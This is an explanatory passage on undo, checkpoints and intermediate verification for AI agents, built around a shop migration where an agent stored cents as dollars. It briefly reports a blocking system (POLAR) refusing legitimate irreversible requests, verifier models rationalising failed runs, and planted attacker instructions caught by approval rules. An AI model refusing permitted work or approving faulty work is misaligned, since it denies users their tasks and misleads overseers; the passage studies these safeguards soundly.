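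Several coding agents now have built-in checkpoints, but most of these cover less than AgentRewind's. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a message. If the shop's owner had started the whole migration with one message, the only checkpoint would have been from before step 1. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

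Claude Code users can restore the files, the conversation or both from a checkpoint. The checkpoints cover changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but not those made by shell commands, which usually include database imports. They also miss most edits by helper agents and most changes made outside the session. Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents on the same software restores files but not the conversation, much like the version of AgentRewind that succeeded 65.9% of the time.

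Other products have similar limits. In July 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, described its checkpoints as local copies of the agent's changes that the editor deletes automatically. The checkpoints in Kiro's command-line agent last only until the session ends and don't cover files outside the working folder, according to AWS's documentation from April 2026. Such checkpoints can help if a mistake surfaces during the run, but not if it surfaces weeks later. Anthropic and Cursor tell users to rely on Git for permanent history.

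The agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, creates checkpoints at milestones, such as when it finishes a feature. A rollback can restore the files, the development database and the agent's memory together, though in June 2026 Replit's documentation still described restoring the database as an option that users had to select.

A rollback on Replit never changes the production database, which has a separate recovery tool. That tool can restore the data to any second within the past seven days by default, or 28 days on some plans. Users have to match the code to the restored data themselves. The shop's owner discovered the mistake after ten days, too late for the seven-day window. The 28-day window would have reached back far enough, but restoring the data would have erased the new orders.

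## Which actions can be undone, and for how long

Restoring a checkpoint brings back only the data saved in it. Restoring the shop's new database to its state before the import removes the wrong amounts, but it can't take back a sales figure that the owner has already sent to the bank. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on what it affected, what somebody saved beforehand, and what has happened since.

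### Restoration, compensation and permanent effects

Exact restoration returns everything an action changed to its earlier state. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one and leaves a difference people can accept. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but the card statement still shows the charge and the refund. An effect is irreversible if no later action can undo it or make up for it, as when a customer has read an email containing someone else's address.

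*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, from a version history or a copy made before the action. Whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper uses these conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes, illustrated here with actions from the shop.

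| Class | Example | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Counting the rows in the old database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable at a known, limited cost | Charging a card that the shop can refund for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Changing who can log in to the database | Ask every time |
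| R4, irreversible | Emailing customers | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action with several effects belongs to the class of its least recoverable effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes measure how recoverable an action is, not how harmful it is. A $1,250 charge for a mug can be refunded, but the customer may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives.

A tool's name is often not enough to tell whether its action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They used different methods to control the browsers, which may explain why Safari's result differed.

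### How the way back closes

At step 90, the shop's import met all three conditions. The new table was empty beforehand, the agent could delete every row it added, and nobody outside had seen the amounts. By the end of the month, the same import may meet none of them. The backup from before the import may be gone, and the agent's temporary password may have expired, so someone else would have to restore the data. A customer may also have returned an old mug and been refunded $1,250.

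Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that an outsider acts on one of the wrong amounts. The chance that nobody has done so is 35% after ten days (0.9¹⁰) and 4% after thirty. Once someone has acted, the amounts are no harder to correct, but money has left the shop and the owner has to ask for it back.

Legitimate work also accumulates after the mistake, like the shop's ten days of new orders. Restoring the original state exactly can destroy that work, so Waghmare and Sufi treat preserving it as a separate requirement.

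### Undoing an edit after someone else has worked on the file

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. They made an edit as an agent would, sometimes added a second person's edit, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. The first was to restore the copy saved before the edit. The second was to restore it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's change from later ones.

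| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | Stops and keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | Stops and keeps the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |

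The results were the same for all four variants of the text. Stopping protects the later edit, but it leaves the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

They found similar problems in Git, the version-control program. The usual way to undo a commit, a saved set of changes, is to move the project's history back by one commit. This worked for an ordinary commit, but if a colleague had since added another, it removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

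An agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also deleted that row. The standard rollback command did not restore a changed value, because the tool had made each change permanent before returning its result.

A conditional reversal worked for changed values. It put the old value back only in rows that still held the value the agent had written, so later changes survived, whether they were to the same rows or different ones.

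The shop could use this method at the end of the month. For each imported order, the repair would set the amount to 12.50 only if it still read 1250.00. It would not change new orders or any old order that a clerk had corrected by hand. This works only if someone kept a list of the imported orders and the amounts the import wrote.

These experiments show that particular undo methods can fail, but not how often they fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose the Git and database tests to check specific claims, covering 16 situations with two sample texts each. The later edits always came before the recovery began, so the tests don't cover a colleague saving a file during recovery.

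### How reliable the ratings are

Waghmare and Sufi also published ratings for 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They rated 62% of the tools as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. AI helped draft the ratings, and Sufi was the only reviewer. Of 148 ratings that Sufi completed, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. However, 139 of the 148 were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches, so the review was not independent.

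Agreement was lowest for the restorable class. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools that the draft had labeled restorable and kept only one there, moving fifteen to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Much of the disagreement was over what to assume about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it. A company that let its agent act freely on every tool labeled "restorable" would be relying on the least settled labels in the list.

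### Sagas

Database designers faced a related problem with long transactions in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear, and a long one holds resources that shorter ones need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each with a compensating transaction that makes up for it. If a later one fails, the system runs the compensations for those already completed. Other users can see the effects of each short transaction as soon as it finishes, so its compensation may have to make up for something that people have already acted on.

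*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to language models. In its example, a group of agents books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with a flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. Some cancellations carry fees, so the traveller may lose a little money. The system also records which bookings depend on which others, so it can work out what to cancel and replan only the affected part.

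Their tests provide little evidence of how well compensation works. The tests used four planning problems, such as getting wedding guests to a photo session on time, and the paper discusses the plans case by case without reporting success rates. No agent made or cancelled a real booking. The tests showed why a record of completed actions matters, though. When a traffic alert arrived at 1:00, DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport, although the driver had already reached it at 12:40.

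A saga starts compensating when something fails. Every part of the shop's migration reported success, so a saga would have run to the end without compensating for anything.

### STRATUS: undo, then try again

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Unlike a saga, it aims to restore the exact starting state. It groups up to 20 commands into one transaction and keeps a stack of what they changed. It then compares the severity of the fault before and after the transaction, using a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If severity has risen, the system undoes the changes in reverse order.

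Severity may rise in the middle of a transaction. Moving work off a faulty machine, for example, might raise it from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the system would keep that result. It would undo a software update that left severity at 30, up from 15. A short proof shows that the service is never worse at the end of a transaction than when the repair began, provided every undo is exact and only one agent changes the service at a time. To help meet those conditions, the system blocks or replaces destructive commands, for example by moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

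Chen, Pan and colleagues compared three versions on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little until the system cleaned up after each failed attempt. The best competing agent solved six of the problems in 223 seconds on average. On a second set of 18 problems, the full system solved half, compared with 9% for that benchmark's own agent. But in eight of these, restarting the failing components was enough, because the artificial fault did not survive a restart, as many real faults would. The models date from 2024. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains impractical for some changes, such as those involving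 outside systems.

The method also depends on a measure that gets worse when the agent makes a mistake. The shop's import triggered no alerts and left every machine healthy, so this system would have kept it.

### Cordon: hold outside effects until the end

Another approach is to delay actions that can't be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and holds its messages and other outside requests in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

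Checking all the steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may leak the key. Because the system tracks which results went into which messages, it can stop the message before anyone reads it.

In tests on 45 risky tasks, an agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen, Dong and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, and they built the versions of the other defences themselves. On ordinary benchmark tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

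They also tested recovery in 15 trials based on five failed runs. Work could resume after all 15 of Cordon's rollbacks, but after none that used Git's restore or reset command alone. Those Git rollbacks typically left 73 differences because Git doesn't track every file. When a command that deletes untracked files was added, work could resume after 12 of 15 rollbacks. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

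With Cordon and someone approving every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks were about a quarter shorter with Cordon, partly because the agent made fewer model calls. These figures imply a wait of about 12 seconds per task. If the owner is asleep, approval takes much longer, and everything in the outbox is delayed too.

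Delay also causes a problem when the agent needs a reply. If the shop's agent has to ask the payment company a question at step 30 and use the answer at step 40, the question can't wait in the outbox until step 200. The task then has to be split into parts, and anything released after an early part can't be recalled if a later part fails. Holding a long task open also brings back the problem that sagas were meant to solve, because the shop keeps taking orders while the agent works on its temporary copy.

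Cordon's rules cover things like leaked secrets, mass deletions and missing authority, so they would not have caught the error with the cents. But if the migration had also emailed customers copies of their old receipts, the outbox would have held thousands of those emails, and someone glancing at the first few before release might have questioned the mug's price.

### A migration in stages

The shop could also have planned its migration so that each stage could be undone. Suppose the owner had kept one database and asked the agent to convert the amounts from cents to dollars while the shop stayed open, and the agent still treated the old amounts as dollars. Database engineers often make this kind of change by adding the new structure beside the old one and removing the old one last, a method called expand and contract.

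| Stage | Does it expose the error? | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Add an empty dollar column beside the old column | No | Delete the new column |
| Write new orders to both columns and copy in the old orders | No, because every write succeeds | Clear the new column |
| Compare the two columns | Only if their values come from separate calculations | Clear the new column |
| Switch reports and other readers to the new column | Yes, if someone knows what the figures should be | Switch them back |
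| Delete the old column | No | A backup, if one still exists |

Comparing the old and new columns can miss the error. If the agent fills the new column by copying the old one, a March order for a mug is 1250 in one and 1250.00 in the other, so the two match. New orders are a better test if the new software calculates their amounts from the price list. It then writes 12.50 where the old program writes 1250, and the two differ by a factor of 100 on every new order. An agent that is sure of its assumption might blame the new software and multiply its figures by 100, so a mismatch this large should stop the migration until a person has looked at it.

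Switching the readers one at a time gives another chance to catch the error, and the sales report is a good one to start with. The owner can run it for the previous month and compare it with the copy on file, which shows $60,000 where the new report shows $6,000,000. No customer or staff member depends on the new column yet, so clearing it and copying the amounts again correctly fixes the error.

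Deleting the old column doesn't reveal any errors, and it removes the easiest source for a repair. The owner should wait to delete it until people have used the new figures for every purpose that matters. A month is enough to cover the sales report, but a field used only in the annual tax return may need a year. A second column of 30,000 numbers takes up almost no storage, but keeping the two columns consistent takes work, because every program that corrects an amount has to correct it in both.

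### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) roughly estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by customers' agents were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but that figure is probably too high because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

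Irreversible calls can be rare and still occur in most long tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one. Such calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, so many runs would have none and some would have dozens.

Claude classified the calls one at a time and could not tell real work from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where actions are relatively easy to undo. A single call also doesn't show what later work will depend on it. The shop's import would have counted as reversible, because it could still be undone on the day it ran.

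### Does asking for approval work?

Making the agent ask before each risky step is one safeguard, but people who face constant requests may stop reading them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

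The figures fit that account, but they don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. Some may have grown tired of approval requests. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may also come from people adjusting their settings. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in rules that let agents work with fewer interruptions.

Better classification of actions does not always reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary office and customer-service tasks. The rules would have paused the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, while asking before every change would have paused it 1,895 times. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a pause. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions, the rules caught all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for asking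 before every change, but this result concerns attacks rather than an agent's own mistakes.

Automatically blocking risky actions means people don't have to approve them, but agents may complete fewer tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that refuses any call it can't find a good enough way to undo. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, average scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations. They rose for four of the six models on airline tasks, but on retail tasks gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Many legitimate requests involve an irreversible action, and an agent that refuses to take it can't fulfill the request. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

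The objection is strongest against asking for approval at every step. Only a few steps in the shop's migration remove a way to undo the work, mainly the switch to the new database and the deletion of the old data, and an owner can give those proper attention. The content of the request matters as much as its timing. An owner asked to approve "import 30,000 orders into an empty table" would probably agree, as Grigorev did with the destroy command. If the request included three sample orders, one of them a mug at $1,250.00, the owner would have a reason to refuse.

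## Checking the work before it is finished

Reviewing the three sample orders in that approval request would be intermediate verification, which means checking part of the work before the task is finished. Checkpoints and undo help only once somebody knows something is wrong, so both depend on such checks. But checks take time, miss some errors and raise false alarms, so it matters what they cover and when they happen.

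### Four things to check

A check can cover an assumption, an action the agent is about to take, the resulting state, or part of the final product. The table gives a plausible example of each for the shop.

| What the check covers | Check at the shop | Does it catch the cents error? |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption | At step 13, compare one order in the old database with its printed receipt | Yes |
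| The proposed action | At step 89, confirm that the import will write to the new, empty table | No |
| The resulting state | After the import, compare the sums of the amounts in the two databases | No |
| The partial product | At step 110, print an invoice and compare it with the price list | Yes |

The receipt and the price list reveal the error because people wrote them in dollars before the migration began. The other two checks don't include any amount whose unit is certain, but small changes would fix that. The request to run the import could show sample orders, and the database check could compare last month's total with the sales report the owner has on file.

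All four checks would then work, but the earliest one saves the most effort because almost nothing depends on the assumption yet. Assumptions are hard to check systematically, though, because an agent makes them at almost every step and rarely labels them, so it makes sense to start with those that many later steps rely on. The unit of the amounts would be among the first to check, since the import, the tests and every sales report depend on it.

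### When a person should check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop and ask its user to confirm the work so far. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as booking travel and editing images. Most people checked whether the result looked right, searched the record from the beginning for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. In five of the 40 trials, participants missed an error. In three of those, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

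The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i. For each possible next check, at step j, the model adds up the expected time:

- the time to confirm step j
- if everything is right, the expected time for the remaining steps
- if the first error is at some step m, the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one, redo steps m to j, and complete the task from there

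The calculation weights each possible position of the first error by its probability. It works backwards from the last step, so it already has the best schedule for later steps when it reaches earlier ones. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85–90%. After step 1, the best schedule is to check at steps 2, 3 and 5.

To test the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted one error at the same position in both versions. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

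Intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Catching an early error saves more rework. In a ten-step task, an error at step 2 means redoing nine steps if it surfaces at the end, but only four if a check at step 5 catches it. An error at step 9 means redoing two steps either way, so the check at step 5 only adds time.

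The savings would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the comparison covers only runs that contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and the extra checks would save nothing in those runs. Waiting for the agent also made up 78% of the measured time. A shop owner would not sit and watch a migration for hours, so waiting would matter less and interruptions more.

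The model also assumes that once a user confirms a step, all earlier steps are correct. That works for errors anyone can see, such as a wrong item in a shopping cart. But if the shop's owner confirmed the work at step 100 because the row counts matched, a later search would start at step 101 and miss the error at step 12. Trusting a checkpoint because it passed a check carries the same risk.

### Choosing which steps to check

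Most steps only gather information, such as reading a file or looking up an order. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined whether steps that change something, or "mutating" steps, matter more. They used customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop, where 14–18% of steps were mutating. For each run, they compared the number of changes and the number of look-ups with those in a correct solution, and estimated how each difference affected the odds of success.

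For Claude Sonnet 4 on the shop's tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 92%. If the agent would otherwise have had a 60% chance of success, one extra or missing change would lower it to about 11%, while one extra or missing look-up would lower it only to about 58%. Across three models, each extra or missing change cut the odds by 55–92% on shop tasks and by 87–96% on airline tasks. (The paper's abstract swaps these two ranges.) Each extra or missing look-up cut the odds by 1–19%.

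The result is partly due to the benchmark, which grades a run mainly by its outcome, so an extra refund almost automatically fails the task. The result also depends on how many changes the agent made, not on what they contained. The shop's agent ran one import, as a correct run would, so by this measure it made no mistake.

It makes sense to check an agent's work just before it changes something, because that is usually when a false belief causes harm. The SABER system has a second model describe each proposed change in plain language and ask the user to confirm it, which interrupts about one turn in six. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the change and filters old material out of the context. Together, these measures raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 11% on shop tasks and 7% on software repairs. Claude's rose by 9% and 7%. On the customer-service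 tasks, though, the users were simulated by a language model that had the customer's instructions and didn't tire of repeated confirmation requests.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) chose which steps to check by their position in the workflow. They planted faults in more than 100 workflows, in which each step passes its result to the next, and measured how much the final answer suffered. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined many earlier results were also more vulnerable. Their system therefore checks the last step, then the first, then those with the most inputs, until it has used up its budget.

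A budget is necessary because checking one output could cost up to 53 times as much as producing it, and take up to 29 times as long. Sherlock raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking. It starts the next steps while the check is still running and goes back if the check finds a problem, which cut running time by up to 48.7%. Starting early suits mathematics and coding problems, where going back only uses more computation, but an agent that did this could email the shop's customers before the check on their invoices had finished.

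*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) makes an exception for such cases. The system also checks a model's reasoning while the model continues to work, but any action that writes data has to wait for the result. The checks are short programs that a leading model writes in advance from a company's policy document. On a set of telephone-support tasks, they raised the completion rate of Qwen3-30B, a small model, from 32% to 87%. However, a policy rule such as "confirm the customer's identity before changing a plan" is relatively easy to turn into a program, and nobody at the shop had written a rule to check whether the amounts were in cents.

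### Misses, false alarms and second opinions

Suppose a verifier catches 80% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and checks every step of a 200-step run that contains two errors. On average it catches 1.6 errors and raises 9.9 false alarms (5% of 198). Only about one alarm in seven is real, so whoever investigates the alarms may stop taking them seriously. The verifier also has a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two errors.

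Checking fewer steps can reduce false alarms without missing more errors. If the same verifier checks only the 30 steps that change something, and both errors show up there, it still catches 1.6 of them on average but raises only 1.4 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are real. It cannot catch an error in a step it skips.

How much a second check helps depends on whether the verifier misses the same errors each time. If the misses are independent, a second check reduces the share of errors missed from 20% to 4%. But if the verifier can never detect a particular fifth of errors, the share stays at 20% however often it runs. More checks may still add false alarms, and if these fall on different steps each time, two checks of all 200 steps raise about 19.

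*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) found this kind of blind spot in language models that judge whether an agent has done its job. It tested 14 models, some with extended reasoning, on about 1,300 runs on websites and desktop computers. The models approved too many failed runs. GPT-5 recognized 78% of the failures, and the weakest model only 34%. In one typical case, a user asked for the cheapest product of a certain kind, the agent bought the first search result without comparing prices, and the verifier gave reasons why this was acceptable.

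Asking the same verifier several times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference. One verifier recognized 47% of the failed website runs with a single judgment and 48% with a majority vote. On desktop tasks, the figures were 63% and 62%. Voting didn't help because it removes random mistakes, and these were not random. Using a different model for the verifier than for the agent did not remove the bias either.

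Changing the order in which the verifier received its information helped. In self-grounded verification, the verifier first sees only the task and the opening screen, and describes what good work would involve. It then sees the run and judges it against that description. A verifier that has just written that the agent should sort the products by price is less likely to accept a purchase of the first result. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 76% of failed runs instead of 55%, though it approved 88% of successful runs instead of 94%.

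The method also worked while agents were still running. On website tasks, an agent without a verifier succeeded 45% of the time. An ordinary verifier raised this to 46%, and a self-grounded one to 54%, at about twice the agent's original token use. In a robot task, the ordinary verifier, which approved work too easily, lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the self-grounded one raised it to 32%.

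A self-grounded verifier might have helped the shop. A model asked what a sound migration of orders requires could well mention units and currencies, but it may be less likely to mention them if it reads the agent's plan first. The verifier would still need a receipt or a price list to confirm which ones the orders used, and the earlier tests of finding first mistakes suggest that it could easily miss the relevant step in a long run.

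### A million steps without an error

Long tasks can succeed when every step has a good check. The longest example is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution at once usually failed with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

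Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The input included no earlier reasoning, so a confused answer could influence later calls only if the system accepted it.

The system accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins by a margin of k with probability

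1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a per-step accuracy p of 99.9% and a voting margin k of 3, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, a run at the same accuracy would go wrong after about 1,000 steps on average. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks remain practical. The actual run solved the puzzle without an error.

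The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but the same mistake recurred on some moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Errors were much more common in answers longer than about 700 tokens, and badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning. The system discarded both kinds of answer instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

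Voting checks only whether the model's answers agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. It worked here because the right move was the most common answer at every step. If a model gave the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead would lower its accuracy to 23%. Copies of the shop's agent might likewise all vote for dollars. The researchers also supplied the puzzle's strategy in every prompt, so the votes tested how well the model carried out the plan but couldn't show whether the plan was right. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test long chains of model calls.

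### Proofs that a computer checks

In some mathematics projects, agents also had to work out much of the plan. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. They used Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the work took 11 days and produced 29,511 linked theorems in about 13 million lines. People set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

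The agents and the team used different checks at each stage.

| Stage | Check | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone proves a statement | Other agents usually look for reasons why it might be false | A false or badly worded statement |
| Each proof | Lean checks it against the statements it relies on | A gap in the reasoning |
| The whole proof | The team recompiles everything as a single project | A missing proof or an extra assumption |
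| The final result | One program compares the theorem with a reference version, and a second, independent checker goes through the proof | A misstated theorem or a fault in the first checker |

Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement, so the first check mainly saved time. Without it, agents could have spent days trying to prove a false statement or building on one. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and finished that branch of the proof in less than three hours.

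On the last day, one agent reviewed a false statement, argued that it was true, and approved it. Another agent worked out a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. A second reviewer who repeated the first one's argument might have made the same mistake, so using a different method mattered more than adding a second review.

Lean alone did not make the project succeed. Anthropic found that agents in earlier attempts made some progress but then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of all the statements, showing how they depend on each other and which still need a proof. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. Once Lean has accepted a proof, later agents can reuse it without trusting the agent that wrote it.

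In October, Axiom Math completed an even larger project, formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as spanning about 15,000 pages and more than 500 articles. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They worked from a plan with about 100 milestones, and Lean checked every logical step.

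The project also exposed errors that people had missed. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) ("AI completes the largest proof in human history, and a mathematician bursts into tears") reports 34 major logical gaps in the published work. One was in a 1986 proof by John Walter that relied on a false claim. The agents and two specialists closed the gap by proving a new theorem. No reader had checked every step as strictly as Lean does, so the flaw had gone unnoticed for 40 years even though other mathematicians relied on the result.

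In both projects, Lean rejected a faulty proof as soon as an agent submitted it, so the error went undetected for only minutes or hours. Agents rarely get such quick and reliable feedback on other work.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A theorem about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. If a mistake in one of a theorem's conditions rules out every case in this way, the proof can be correct without establishing anything useful.

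The shop could have the same problem if someone formally proved that the import program copies every amount from the old database to the new one unchanged. The proof would be correct, but the shop needed a program that divides every amount by 100. More checking against the specification would not reveal the error, because the specification itself is wrong.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a favorable case because its statement takes one line and mathematicians already had a reference version to compare it with. The project's intermediate results are less safe to reuse because it proves several famous theorems only in the restricted form that the final proof needs. Its documentation warns against citing them as the general versions. This doesn't affect the final theorem, but someone who picked a result by its familiar name could build on something weaker than they expected.

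In most projects, people still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025), a member of another formalization project says the team checked critical statements by hand. In Bhat and colleagues' work, a model can prove that a checking program matches a formal version of a company's policy, but a person has to confirm that the formal version matches the policy itself.

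The checker can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described one that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of a few lines. Two ways of running the same text operation gave different results, which allowed a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's core checker, and the developers have since fixed it. Listing the proof's assumptions revealed the trick, because they included an extra one about compiled code. Anthropic's Fermat proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions, so it could not have used this trick.

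Tests of ordinary software are much weaker than proofs, since they cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and some tests are wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found that the expected answer to one task in their shop benchmark exchanged a product for the identical product, although the shop's policy required a different version. An agent that followed the policy would have failed. Andrade and colleagues found a benchmark script with the opposite problem. It accepted the purchase of the first search result as the cheapest without requiring the agent to compare prices.

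### Work without a cheap check

Some checks are missing only because nobody has written them. A company with clear refund rules can turn them into programs, and a shop can compare a few receipts before it moves its orders. Other work is harder to check partway through, no matter how much effort people put into checking.

Checking is difficult when there is no agreed right answer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants could not say whether that was an error. Only the traveller can decide, and may not be able to until after the trip.

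A check can also take nearly as long as the work itself. If an agent reads 500 customer interviews and reports the main complaints, a reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that each quotation is real. But to find out whether the agent missed a more common complaint, the reviewer would have to read most of the interviews.

The evidence needed to check a design decision may not exist yet. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents wrote programs that could pass every test at one stage and still be hard to extend at the next. Tests of the first version could not fully show how well it would accommodate a feature nobody had asked for yet. The same is true of a new pricing policy or a research plan, because the useful evidence comes later, from customers or experiments.

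In such cases, it can help to carry a small part of the work through to its final use before doing the rest. A programmer can add a second feature early to see whether the design allows it, and a company can try new prices on one product. The shop could have moved one month of orders first and run the sales report on them. The owner would have noticed the inflated total even without suspecting a problem with cents.
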